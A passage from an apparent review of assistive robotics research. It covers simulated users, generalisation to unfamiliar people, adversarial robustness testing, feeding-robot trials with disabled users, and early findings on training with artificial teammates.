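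The robot observes the position and orientation of its tool, the angles of its seven joints, the force on the tool, and the positions of the person's main arm joints. The simulated person's observations include the angles of their own joints, much as people can feel where their limbs are. In the versions of the task that later studies used, only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer it from how the person moves.

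Both receive the same reward, which adds points as the tool gets close to the itch and scratches it, and subtracts points for moving fast, pressing anywhere except the itch, or pressing too hard. The penalties are a rough model of what people dislike.

Erickson and colleagues first trained robots with a simulated person who held still. The best of four commercial robot models succeeded in 54 per cent of itch-scratching trials. They then used *co-optimisation*, in which the simulated person is a second learning agent that trains alongside the robot for the same reward. The person learned, for example, to rotate an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath it, and success rose to 68 per cent. Success rose more in other tasks, from 24 to 81 per cent in bed bathing and from 26 to 89 per cent in dressing.

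Co-optimisation tends to produce a simulated person who suits one specific robot. Suppose that, early in training, the robot happens to approach the arm from above more often than from the side. The person then gets more reward for turning the arm upwards, which increases the reward for approaching from above, and the pair settles into that routine. Self-play produces similar conventions, but here the partners have different bodies and separate policies.

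Erickson and colleagues tested each robot only with the person it had trained with, so the 68 per cent is comparable to a self-play score. Training together did not help every robot. The Baxter robot's average reward for scratching an itch fell from 225 to 83 when the person could move.

### Inferring what a new user needs

A robot cannot train with every possible user, but it might be able to work out what kind of user it is helping. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this called Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding (PALM). They designed it for *out-of-distribution users*, people whose behaviour lies outside the range covered by the robot's training partners.

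PALM has four steps:

1. An encoder network takes in the last four time steps of the interaction and compresses them into four numbers, *z*.
2. A second network predicts the person's next movement from *z*. If the prediction is good, *z* must contain something useful about how this person behaves.
3. The robot's policy chooses an action from *z* and the current observation.
4. With a new user, the robot records some interaction and adjusts the encoder to predict that person's movements better.

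In training, the two networks minimise ‖predicted movement − actual movement‖² + *c*·KL. The KL term measures how far the distribution of *z* departs from a bell curve, and *c* sets the term's weight. The KL term encourages the encoder to give similar people similar values of *z*, so that a new user's value might be close to those of the familiar users they most resemble. The robot's policy trains at the same time.

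Earlier methods had the encoder predict the reward instead. That does not suit assistance, because a robot in someone's home receives no reward signal. It can, however, check its predictions against the person's observed movements. A low reward is also ambiguous, since a robot can do equally badly with two people who need different things.

In a toy task that illustrates the intended effect, a robot arm has to move a person to a hidden point on a circle, and the person pushes at right angles to the direction they want to go. The robot trained with people whose targets covered three quarters of the circle. PALM arranged these people in a ring without receiving their target positions, and placed many of the unfamiliar people in the missing part of the ring. PALM's normalised reward still fell from 0.72 with familiar people to 0.38 with unfamiliar ones.

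For itch scratching, He and colleagues trained many pairs of simulated people and robots together, each pair for a different itch position, and kept the simulated people as training partners. They divided the arms into four areas and held back from training the people with itches in one of them. The table gives the normalised reward for PALM and a plain recurrent network on three sets of users. The recurrent network also uses recent history but does not predict movement in a separate step.

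| Simulated users | PALM, familiar | PALM, unfamiliar | Recurrent network, familiar | Recurrent network, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arms | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, and people who move more or less | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

On the simplest set, the plain network did slightly better than PALM with familiar users but about half as well with unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only with the training partners would have picked the wrong robot. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar users narrows in the lower rows, mainly because the robots perform poorly with both groups.

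Much of PALM's lead over the plain network seems to come from design differences other than movement prediction, such as giving the policy the current observation alongside the summary of recent history. When the researchers removed the prediction step and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score with unfamiliar users on the simplest set was 0.50, against 0.48 with prediction. The two versions were also nearly equal on the hardest set. Prediction helped somewhat more in the toy task and on the middle set.

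Adapting to the new user raised the scores only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51, from 0.49 to 0.50 and from 0.26 to 0.29. It first required 25 trials with that user, or about 150 seconds of contact, during which the robot acted on a policy that did not yet fit the person. This could have serious consequences for a patient, though it matters little in a simulator.

These unfamiliar users were fairly similar to the familiar ones, since both came from the same training process and differed mainly in where they itched. In an extra bathing experiment, PALM's advantage was smaller. The researchers suspect that a robot could do well in that task by staying in contact with the forearm while the person turned the forearm. Real users with limited movement may be unable to compensate for the robot's limitations in this way.

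He and colleagues write that PALM works best with people similar to the training population and would probably fail with someone who acted against it, because it has no fallback safety policy. Such a policy would have the robot take a simpler action, such as stopping or retreating, when it should not trust what it has learned. Instead, PALM always produces some value of *z* and acts on it, however unusual the user's behavior.

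### Searching for natural movements that make the robot fail

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called RIGID to search for human movements that cause failures an average score would hide. Almost any robot fails if the simulated person thrashes about, so an unrestricted search would not be very informative. It is more useful to find out how badly the robot can do while the person still moves plausibly.

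The search keeps the robot's policy fixed and trains a new policy for the simulated person, π′, to maximise

−R(π_R, π′) − λ · D(π′ ‖ π_H).

Here R is the reward the robot earns with this person, so the minus sign means the person gains when the robot does badly. The divergence D measures how far the new movements depart from those of the normal simulated person, π_H, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. When λ is zero, the person does whatever harms the robot's performance most, and when it is very large, the person moves almost normally.

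The researchers estimate the divergence by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new movements from recordings of the normal ones. The discriminator keeps learning during the search, so the simulated person has to keep finding movements that it classifies as normal. Each value of λ yields one policy, which the researchers plot as a point. The horizontal axis shows the policy's naturalness, the share of its movements that the discriminator classifies as normal. The vertical axis shows how badly the robot did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

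The line through the outermost points is the *natural-adversarial frontier*. Along it, the search found no way to make the robot do worse without making the person's movements less natural. The frontier falls steeply for a robust robot as soon as the movements become even slightly natural, but it stays high for a fragile one. The area under the frontier summarizes this in one number, which is smaller for a more robust robot. He and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve, because a robot with a small area can still fail dangerously in response to a single movement.

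Naturalness can jump suddenly as λ changes, so the method tries more values of λ wherever it finds a large jump. One frontier took 54 training runs and about 648 hours of processor time, which is a lot for one robot doing one task but worthwhile if it prevents an injury.

#### What the search found

The researchers simplified the itch-scratching task to two possible itch positions, one on the forearm and one on the upper arm. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced robots that succeeded nearly every time with the person they had trained with. RIGID found many failures in these robots in the middle of the naturalness scale, between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the failures it found across the study, the robot hit the person in the head.

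The researchers then compared the search with real people, who used a headset and hand controller to take the simulated person's place in virtual reality. Eight novices watched a few successful trials and then did the task in their own way. Separately, one of the researchers acted as an expert user and tried to cause collisions with the robot. For both robots tested, the novices' and the expert's movements fell below the frontier, so the search had found similarly natural movements that led to worse outcomes. The expert also reported that the robot with the larger area under its frontier was easy to break, since extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable rotation.

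He and colleagues conclude that the frontier can predict how a robot will do in use. The evidence is encouraging but thin, consisting of two robots, eight novices and one expert's impression. It also does not establish that the frontier encloses every possible failure. When the researchers repeated the search with another measure of naturalness, they found some failures that the original search had missed.

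Fifteen more novices helped test whether the discriminator's naturalness scores matched human judgment. After watching the original simulated person move, they compared a movement found by RIGID with a real user's movement that had a similar score, and judged the two about equally close to the original. This supports using the discriminator to measure resemblance to that simulated person, but the judges were not asked how a person with a motor impairment would move.

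The last experiment compared four ways of training the robot.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary training, then more training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

According to the paper's text, existing robustness methods improve on ordinary training, but its table shows a larger area for PALM, which means PALM was less robust. Only training with three simulated people reduced the area, and it also lowered the success rate to 83 per cent. The comparison was slightly uneven, because PALM had trained with itches anywhere on both arms and the ordinary robot with only two positions. Frontiers also differ between ordinary robots trained with different random seeds, and the table gives no margin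 of error. A difference of 0.038 may therefore mean little, but these numbers do not support the claim that PALM made the robot more robust.

The clear winner had an advantage because the researchers tested it with the same kind of search that had supplied some of its training cases. They had picked out the worst failures with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, added them to the training population so that they made up 15 per cent of practice, and resumed training. The result still indicates that a robot can learn to handle such movements without getting worse at ordinary ones, but it is much weaker evidence about failures that this search tends to miss.

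#### Natural for whom?

The most important limit is that the discriminator learned what counts as "natural" from 40 recorded trials, about ten minutes of movement, all from a simulated person who had learned to move through co-optimisation. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only as good as this model and recommend using data from real people.

Someone with spasms or a fixed elbow may move in ways that the simulated person never did. The discriminator would class their everyday movements as unnatural, and a developer might then dismiss a failure with that person as far-fetched. The search needs examples from the people who will use the robot, because recordings of people without impairments would not remove the problem.

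The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so the failures it helps to find depend mostly on unusual positions. A person who starts to help and then hesitates may pass through ordinary positions at an awkward time, and RIGID is poorly suited to searching for such behavior.

### Hundreds of simulated users

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Assistive Gym, shortens a typical training run from roughly eight hours to about 20 minutes. It covers scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, bed bathing and repositioning a weak arm. It is faster partly because its physics is simpler, with rigid shapes in place of soft skin and cloth.

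The simulated people come from 630 person–robot pairs that were optimised together for each task, after which the robots were discarded. These people differ in their conventions, their disabilities, how fast they like the robot to move and how hard they like it to press. Some also dislike repeated poking. Satisfying these preferences accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the reward a robot could earn.

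Hinckeldey and colleagues then trained new robots with five of these people and tested the robots with 625 strangers. They made the test hard on purpose by choosing the five people who cared most about speed. The robots scored significantly lower with strangers, almost entirely because they failed to satisfy new preferences. They could still bring a spoon to a mouth or a sponge to an arm fairly well.

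The simulator includes each person's preferences in the robot's observations, as seven numbers, so the robot did not have to guess what people wanted. However, practice with only five people had apparently not taught it how to use this information. A robot given new users' questionnaire answers would have the same difficulty if it had never practised with answers like theirs. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained the robot with more people or chose the training group at random, so it was partly due to the narrow range of people in training.

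Clashing conventions appeared too, though less often. In cross-play, some combinations of robot and person failed, and in one case from the scratching task, only partners that had trained together did well. Such clashes may be relatively uncommon because the simulated person controls only three arm joints or two neck movements, which leaves few ways to divide the work. There are many more ways to divide the work of helping someone to stand.

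### Lifting people with unfamiliar bodies

In *Learning to Assist*, Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) studied this harder kind of task with a system called AssistMimic. One simulated humanoid, the supporter, helps another, the recipient, get up from the floor or sit up in bed. The recipient has weakened joints and needs physical help. Both learn to follow recordings of two people doing the same thing.

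AssistMimic trains the supporter and the recipient together. Playing back the recipient's recorded movements would be simpler, but the recipient would then rise whether or not anyone helped, and the supporter would learn nothing about giving support. On recordings of people being helped up from the floor, joint training succeeded in 74.9 per cent of trials, compared with 62.4 per cent when the researchers trained the recipient first and then kept its policy fixed. Success meant that both bodies stayed within half a metre of the recorded movement, which is a loose standard for nursing care.

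Two features are meant to help the supporter cope with variation. One adjusts the recorded targets for its hands as the recipient's body moves. The other rewards the supporter for making firm contact when its hands are near the recipient, even if that means departing from the recorded hand movements. The researchers then made the recipient heavier or weaker than in training. The results for bed care were as follows.

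| Version of AssistMimic | Familiar body | Body mass × 1.5 | Hip strength × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 85.8% | 67.8% | 73.2% |
| Without moving hand targets | 85.4% | 49.1% | 62.9% |
| Without the reward for contact | 97.7% | 56.4% | 27.7% |

The version without the contact reward performed best with the familiar body and by far the worst with weak hips. It had learned to copy the recordings closely, which was not enough when the recipient needed more support. As with PALM and the plain recurrent network, ranking by performance with familiar partners gave the wrong order for unfamiliar ones.

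Moving the hand targets made the system perform worse with people getting up from the floor. With the familiar body, it achieved 74.9 per cent with the adjustment and 83.4 per cent without it. With a body 20 per cent heavier, the figures were 57.9 and 73.1 per cent. Shibata and colleagues suggest that recipients move around more in these recordings, which makes the targets unstable. A safeguard that works in bed care may therefore reduce performance when people are getting up from the floor.

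In all these tests, the recipient had a new body but kept the policy it had learned with this particular supporter. Someone who pushes off with the other hand, or tries to stand before the supporter is ready, would differ in behavior as well as body. Cross-play would have tested such differences more directly.

#### Practice with recorded human movement

Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, trained a simulated person and a robot in sequence rather than co-optimising them. The wheeled robot places its two arms under a seated person's armpits to help them stand. In a second task, it lifts the person and carries them a short distance. The simulated person first learned to respond to scripted robot movements. The researchers then froze that policy so that the simulated person could not adapt to the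 robot during the robot's own training.

The simulated person's reward had three parts. One came from a discriminator that compared their movements with recordings of six volunteers, another encouraged variety, and the third rewarded taking part in the task. Realism and variety conflicted. Joint angles varied between trials by only 0.030 radians with the discriminator alone and by 0.141 with the variety reward alone, but in the second case the movements looked nothing like human movement. With both, the angles varied by 0.091 radians and the movements were realistic.

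The robot learned from successful demonstrations by a scripted controller that had exact information about the person's body. The learned policy uses only depth-camera images and the robot's own joint positions. It succeeded in 95.7 per cent of simulated attempts to help someone stand and 74.0 per cent of attempts to lift and carry them.

To test how robots handle unfamiliar levels of strength, Ban and colleagues trained three robots to help people stand: one with people at full strength, one with people at a quarter of that strength, and one with both. They tested all three at full, three-quarters, half and quarter strength. The robot trained with both groups succeeded in 95.7 per cent of trials, the one trained with weak people in 94.0 per cent and the one trained with strong people in 90.3 per cent. These differences are small compared with the variation between test groups. Still, training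 with weak people seems to prepare a robot for stronger people better than the reverse, which would make sense if weaker people depend more on correct support.

The robot with mixed practice was tested on new strengths that lay between two it had trained on. This is easier than handling a strength outside the training range, or one that changes halfway through standing up. The robot also had little practice at recovering from mistakes, because the researchers kept only the successful demonstrations. In some of the failed lifts, it misplaced its arms early and the person could no longer reach the handle they were supposed to hold.

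To confirm that the simulated person really needed help, the researchers also reran 60 successful attempts with the robot stopping its lift partway, when the person was on average 15 centimetres above their seated position. The person failed to stand in all 60 reruns. This result also means that a robot that simply stops could leave someone half-risen and unable to finish standing.

When the system moved from simulation to hardware, with a manikin in place of the simulated person, the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough to help. Ban and colleagues gave the robot another six and a half minutes of real demonstrations before it helped an able-bodied person to stand.

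## What goes wrong when assistive robots are tried with real users?

In trials with real users, assistive robots often misread ordinary movements, lose track of the person's face in difficult lighting, or fail because of routine faults such as a dropped network connection. Users frequently work around these problems. However, several of those who did so at home had helped to develop the robot, and many other trials recruited people without disabilities.

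In robot-assisted feeding, for example, the robot and the diner have to agree on when each bite comes, because food is no help if it arrives while the diner is chewing or talking. Feeding robots have usually offered a bite when the diner presses a button or opens their mouth, or at set times. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that manual triggers are difficult for people with cognitive disabilities and inconvenient when eating with others.

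### Predicting the next bite

In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a deliberate signal from the diner. A motion sensor on the diner's glasses picks up head movements and chewing, and a microphone against the throat picks up speech and swallowing but not sounds in the room.

The training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, who ate from a commercial feeding robot called Obi. They sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement to imitate a severe impairment. Six of them held down a button to bring the spoon closer and released it to stop. For the other eight, a researcher secretly worked the button, watching for cues that caregivers use, such as a glance at the robot or the end of a mouthful. Everyone ate alone for six minutes and in conversation for 12.

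The finished system repeats four steps twice a second:

1. It takes the last second of sensor data and divides it into two halves.
2. For each half, it calculates six simple statistics, such as the average and the range, for the throat signal and for acceleration in each of three directions. This gives 48 numbers.
3. A small neural network converts these numbers into ŷ, the predicted number of seconds until the next bite.
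4. If ŷ ≤ τ, the spoon moves forward. If ŷ > τ, it stops.

A higher threshold τ makes the robot more assertive, so it brings the spoon forward sooner. At the standard setting of six seconds, a prediction of five seconds means "proceed" and a prediction of seven means "stop". Diners choose a setting from 1 to 5, where 3 is the standard.

The predictions are rough. For people left out of the training data, they were off by an average of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. The researchers also compared the system's decisions with those of the participants who had worked the button themselves. The two agreed 66.8 per cent of the time at the standard setting and 70.0 per cent with the best setting for each person. A robot that always moved forward would have agreed 39.6 per cent of the time, so one that never moved would have agreed about 60 per cent.

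These figures probably make the system look worse than it is, because many different timings are acceptable. The same person might bring the spoon forward while chewing one mouthful but wait until the end of the next. The system also makes a new decision every half second, so most mistakes cause only a brief pause or a slightly early approach.

#### The comparison with simpler triggers

Padmanabha and colleagues then recruited 15 more people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, and compared the sensors with two other triggers. One was a timer that brought the spoon every 45 seconds. For the other, the robot asked diners to open their mouths when ready, and the spoon came all the way once a camera detected an open mouth. The robot stood to one side, although it had stood in front during training. Participants tried each method three times in a row, alone and in conversation. The table shows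 how many of the 15 called the timing appropriate, and how many chose "right time" on a scale from very early to very late.

| Trigger | Alone: appropriate | Alone: right time | In conversation: appropriate | In conversation: right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 45 seconds | 8 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Open mouth | 15 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Worn sensors | 15 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Thirteen participants ranked the sensors first overall. When they ate alone, they rated the sensors significantly better than the open-mouth trigger for smoothness and physical effort. In conversation, the 45-second timer did about as well as the sensors on timing. It didn't respond to the diner's behavior, but some people liked being able to anticipate it and plan their talking around it.

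The sensors suited some participants less well than others. One, who speaks slowly and pauses between ideas, felt that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". Another had to stay unnaturally still to get any food. A third observed that to refuse a bite, they had to do something that would pause the arm, such as talk, chew or pretend to chew. Everyone had practised beforehand and learned which movements made the robot pause, so none of them was completely new to the system.

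The last test used a different robot arm in the homes of two people with motor impairments. One has a spinal cord injury and needs food placed inside his mouth. The other has multiple sclerosis and prefers to take food from just outside her mouth. Each ate six bites alone and six in company, and both called the timing appropriate in both settings. The woman said the robot did better than her caregivers, who sometimes watch television instead of her. These results are encouraging, but they cover only 24 bites, and the researchers did not test the other triggers with these two users.

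Both users could choose how assertive the robot was. The man chose the lowest setting and the woman the highest, while all 15 people in the earlier comparison had used the middle one. A setting that works for most students may therefore suit few of the people who need the robot.

### How an open mouth stopped the spoon

In the comparison with 15 people, diners sometimes opened their mouths as the spoon came close, expecting it to keep coming, but the robot stopped. This is probably because opening the mouth moves the jaw and the glasses much as chewing or speaking does. The predicted time to the next bite then rises above the threshold, and the system sends a stop command.

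Both responses are sensible, because nobody can take food with a closed mouth, and a moving jaw during a meal usually means the person is chewing or talking. But together they stop the food just short of an open mouth. The diner may then prolong the problem, because leaning towards the spoon, asking what is wrong and closing the mouth again can all keep the robot still. Holding the mouth open without moving would probably restart it, but few people would think of that.

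Participants used both methods in one session, and opening their mouths made the robot approach with the open-mouth trigger but wait with the other method. The private hints in Hanabi caused the same kind of misunderstanding, but with the robot, one side was a person acting on a lifelong habit.

The training method may explain why the problem did not appear earlier. During data collection, a person controlled the spoon with a button, so an open mouth never stopped it. The model learned to predict bites from recordings in which its predictions had no effect. Once the model controlled the robot, a wrong prediction could delay the bite it was predicting, and the diner's reaction to the delay became the next input. A test on recordings cannot reveal this kind of failure, however many people it includes.

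For the home trial, Padmanabha and colleagues added a rule that once the spoon is within 5 centimetres of the mouth, the robot completes the movement whatever the worn sensors register. This prevents the unwanted stop, but it also means the sensors can no longer halt the robot if the diner coughs, turns away or changes their mind when the spoon is that close. The robot did pause when the woman sneezed, but under the new rule the fork must have been farther away at the time. She also recalled moving her head once without the robot responding. She thought the movement might have been too slight, but the new rule could also explain it.

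The rule makes sense if missed bites are common and late refusals are rare, which is plausible for two experienced users eating soft fruit. It is less clearly right for someone who often coughs or has sudden spasms. One participant in the earlier comparison suggested letting an open mouth start the approach and using the sensors only to slow or stop it. That would still need a camera able to recognise an open mouth near the spoon. The researchers left camera data out of their model because people turn their heads out of view and the camera moves with the arm.

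### Meals in homes, offices and cafeterias

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that controls the arm in that home trial, which feeds users, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. Users can ask for changes in ordinary language, such as having the arm move faster or retreat after every bite. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, translates each request into changes to a fixed list of settings and a few permitted actions.

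Two people who had worked with the robot's developers for more than two years ate six meals with it at home. They were also the two home users in the WAFFLE study. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it successfully in 70 of 76. Researchers had to intervene 18 times, 15 of them for problems with the hardware or the web interface, often a damaged marker on the mug handle or a recurring network fault.

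That count leaves out several misunderstandings that the users resolved themselves:

- **A lean that looked like a nod.** The robot treated a nod as the sign that the person had finished drinking or wiping. When one user leaned forward to take a sip, her head dipped and the robot withdrew the cup too soon. She switched to a button.
- **A failed bite that the robot did not notice.** It went back to the plate for more food with the last piece still on the fork. Users learned to direct it to an empty part of the plate, where it skewered nothing and came back with the same piece.
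- **A request applied too widely.** One user wanted to press a button after each sip. The language model applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well, and she needed several attempts to correct it.
- **Instructions that the user could not see.** While wiping his mouth, the other user had to hold his head still as a signal, but the wiper prevented him from checking the screen that told him so.

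The two users also needed different signals for starting a transfer. By default, the robot started one when it detected a mouth open very wide. This suited the woman, who could talk without triggering it. The man created his own signal for social meals, holding his mouth open continuously, so that talking would not bring the fork.

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) gave the user more direct control. They first worked with a man who has quadriplegia to list what could go wrong at a meal. The user might cough, take half a bite, get drawn into a conversation or no longer want the food. The robot might drop the food or fail to find the user's face. Their robot therefore waits by default for the user's instruction before each main step.

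Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with a feeding robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. When the robot brought food to the mouth, the fork stopped where the person could eat from it every time for five people and 94 per cent of the time for the sixth. But a typical bite took between 60 and 146 seconds, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Some of the delay arose because people who used voice control or a joystick held in the mouth could not operate the robot while chewing or talking.

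Every meal had at least one problem, and researchers intervened 24 times, for instance to move a plate or restart the software. Users varied widely in how much they could fix alone. One resolved eight problems and needed help once, while another resolved two and needed help ten times.

One of the six, a community researcher who had helped develop the system, then used it at home for ten meals over five days. Windows, lamps and shiny surfaces interfered with the program that located his face. At one point it wrongly detected a face in the reflections on his forehead, and a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light, he did not trust the robot to approach by itself because he did not want the fork near his eyes. He steered the arm by remote control instead, and eventually found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth.

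The man ate all ten meals with the robot. At six of them, it delivered at least 80 per cent of bites on its own, and at the other four he combined automatic movement with his own steering. He found eating this way "weirdly empowering", although it took longer than being fed by a person. No adjustment stopped the fork from approaching at eye level. He had also hoped to work while eating, but he had to watch the robot too closely.

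Nanavati and colleagues concede that they underestimated how often users would need to adjust or control the robot. In *Overcooked*, too, people did much of the adapting to agents that could not adapt to them. A diner who understands the system may be able to keep adapting for a whole meal, but this would be hard for someone who is tired, confused or new to the robot.

### Assistance that worked for new people

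Some learned systems have worked well with people who took no part in their training. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) describes a controller for a powered brace that applies force at the ankle to help a person stay upright. Researchers trained it entirely in simulation, with a muscle-driven virtual human that had learned to reproduce about two minutes of one person's movement.

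The researchers then tested the brace on five other people without adjusting it for any of them. It raised their balance threshold, a measure of how much disturbance they could withstand, by 11.8 per cent and reduced their peak sway speed by 28.2 per cent. The simulation had predicted only a 4 per cent improvement in the threshold. The virtual human weighed 74.5 kilograms and the person whose movements it copied weighed 57, so the method tolerated at least some mismatch between bodies.

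Standing balance is probably an easier case than feeding because the wearer and the brace have less to coordinate. When someone tips forward, physics largely determines which way the brace should push, and the wearer doesn't need to signal anything. The right time to offer a bite depends instead on the conversation, the food and what the person wants.

Robot-assisted dressing requires more coordination because the person has to hold out or move an arm while the robot pulls a sleeve over it. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023) tested a single policy, trained in simulation, that dressed real people using images from one depth camera. Across 510 trials, 17 participants held their arms in various poses and wore different garments.

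More recent studies let people move during dressing. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), participants moved freely in one test and made everyday movements, such as using a phone, in another. The new policy got the garment further on than any rival method, handled movement better and felt more comfortable to participants. When a shoulder rose, it tilted the gripper instead of repeating a fixed motion. The results suggest that a robot can learn to follow an unfamiliar person's movements, at least when its camera can see the arm it needs to follow.

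### Who takes part in the trials

Developers have good reasons to begin with people who do not need the robot, since they are easier to recruit and most can push the arm away if something goes wrong. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), nine able-bodied people tried a feeding robot before eight people with disabilities did, and one man with quadriplegia then used it at home. This approach becomes a problem when the later tests with disabled users are very small or never happen. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), Keely, Franco and colleagues tested a new feeding utensil with four people who had physical disabilities, but they recruited 16 people without disabilities to find out how well it worked with different control methods.

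Straps can limit a volunteer's movement, but they do not reproduce a tremor, weak muscles or difficulty swallowing. One person interviewed for the FEAST project has a breathing tube in the throat and must eat slowly. In the WAFFLE system, such a person could choose a more cautious setting, but that changes only how soon the robot acts on a prediction, not what the model has learned about which movements mean chewing. If someone's head shakes constantly, the shaking might make the robot keep waiting. Raising the threshold enough to get the spoon moving could then also bring it forward while the person is chewing. Correcting this would probably require data from people with tremors.

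Short trials with healthy volunteers also understate the effect of fatigue. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) describes a study with 12 people aged 21 to 39, each limited to 22 trials because most participants in earlier sessions had got tired arms. Someone with a weak shoulder would presumably tire much sooner, and their arm might sink or stop halfway through a sleeve. Participants in the study also copied six of the seven arm movements from a video and improvised only one.

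Exoskeleton research has a similar gap. *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026) tested only healthy participants, although the device is meant for rehabilitation. The researchers expect stroke survivors to have different brain signals, to vary more over time and to tire, any of which could make the device less reliable. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (2025) used data from stroke survivors, but only four, walking on a treadmill.

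Involving disabled people as co-developers improves the design, and many of the safeguards in the two feeding systems came from them. But it makes them less suitable as test users, because they know what the robot can do, have practised with it and may want the project to succeed. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that their two users may have found the system less mentally demanding than newcomers would. An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST successfully adapted it to ten invented scenarios, with two interventions from the researchers. This shows that a professional can learn to use the settings, but not that a new patient can.

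These trials included few people who cannot easily explain what they want. The remedies included rewording a request, redesigning a gesture and finding a better resting position for the arm. Someone with dementia may be unable to do any of these things, and would then depend on the robot's first guess or on a caregiver. Trials in public places are also lacking. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) reports that researchers have hardly studied feeding robots in restaurants, and that earlier work on when to offer food during group meals did not include people with disabilities.

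Home robots in 2026 mostly avoid these problems by doing less. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is testing with a couple in New Hampshire. Several times a day, it comes into the living room, offers the husband an exercise video, and reminds him to take his medication, eat lunch or drink water. The reminders are useful because he has dementia and a brain injury, and a badly timed one does little harm.

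Only two commercial feeding robots, Obi and Neater Eater, remain on the market, and Keely and colleagues note that neither is widely used. Obi repeats hand-programmed movements and does not adjust them to the diner's behaviour. Researchers have learned about robots that do adjust mainly from short trials, usually with a team member in the room to restart the software or stop the arm.

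## What happens when people train beside an artificial teammate?

People who train beside an artificial teammate can score about as well as people who train with a human novice, but they communicate differently. It is still unknown whether they carry these communication habits to their next human team. The most complete evidence comes from the Synthetic Teammate project, in which researchers built an artificial pilot for a simulated drone crew. Two later studies, one using a cooking game and one with nursing students, also tested people after training.

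Simulators need artificial teammates because a team exercise requires somebody in every role. If a crew member is unavailable, organisers usually have to recruit and pay an expert to fill in. Sometimes one profession has too few people. Liaw, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human-Controlled Doctor in Virtual Reality Simulation*, give the example of about 1,500 nursing students and 300 medical students. Most of the nursing students then have no doctor to practise with, but an artificial one is available at any hour.

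### A hand-built pilot for a drone crew

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the artificial pilot, and researchers at Arizona State University and a nearby institute tested it with people. Their simulator is based on the ground station of a Predator drone. Three crew members sit at separate consoles and communicate only by text message. The navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits for the next target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether the picture is good. The messages must arrive in roughly this order and on time, because the aircraft keeps moving while people type.

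The artificial pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human thought. Engineers wrote about 2,400 rules for it in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human memory, attention and movement, and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The project shows how people adapt to an artificial partner, but it gives little evidence about how a learned policy fails with a stranger, because the pilot had not learned a policy by practising with partners.

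The artificial pilot was designed to be human-like, including in its delays. It could not read a message and adjust the controls at the same time. To select a waypoint, it stepped through an alphabetical list of 109 names, working out which way to step by recalling chunks of the alphabet, as people do. Myers and colleagues (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, give a good reason for this design. A trainee who practises with a partner that responds instantly and never makes mistakes will learn to expect the same from colleagues in the field.

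People had to adapt to the artificial pilot before the first mission started. It had trouble with the many ways they phrased things, so the researchers gave them message templates to follow. That weakness is dated, since current language models easily handle misspelt, informal text. But because of the templates, some of the communication habits seen in the experiment came from the instructions.

### Did teams with the artificial pilot do as well as human teams?

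The main experiment had 30 teams, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was the cognitive model in the first condition and a novice human in the second. In the third, a researcher played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The other two crew members were always novices. Each team flew five 40-minute missions in one seven-hour session, and the last mission had nearly twice as many targets as the others.

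Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) report the following averages in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*. The first three measures start at 1,000 points, and the simulator deducts penalties from that total.

| Measure | Artificial pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
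| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

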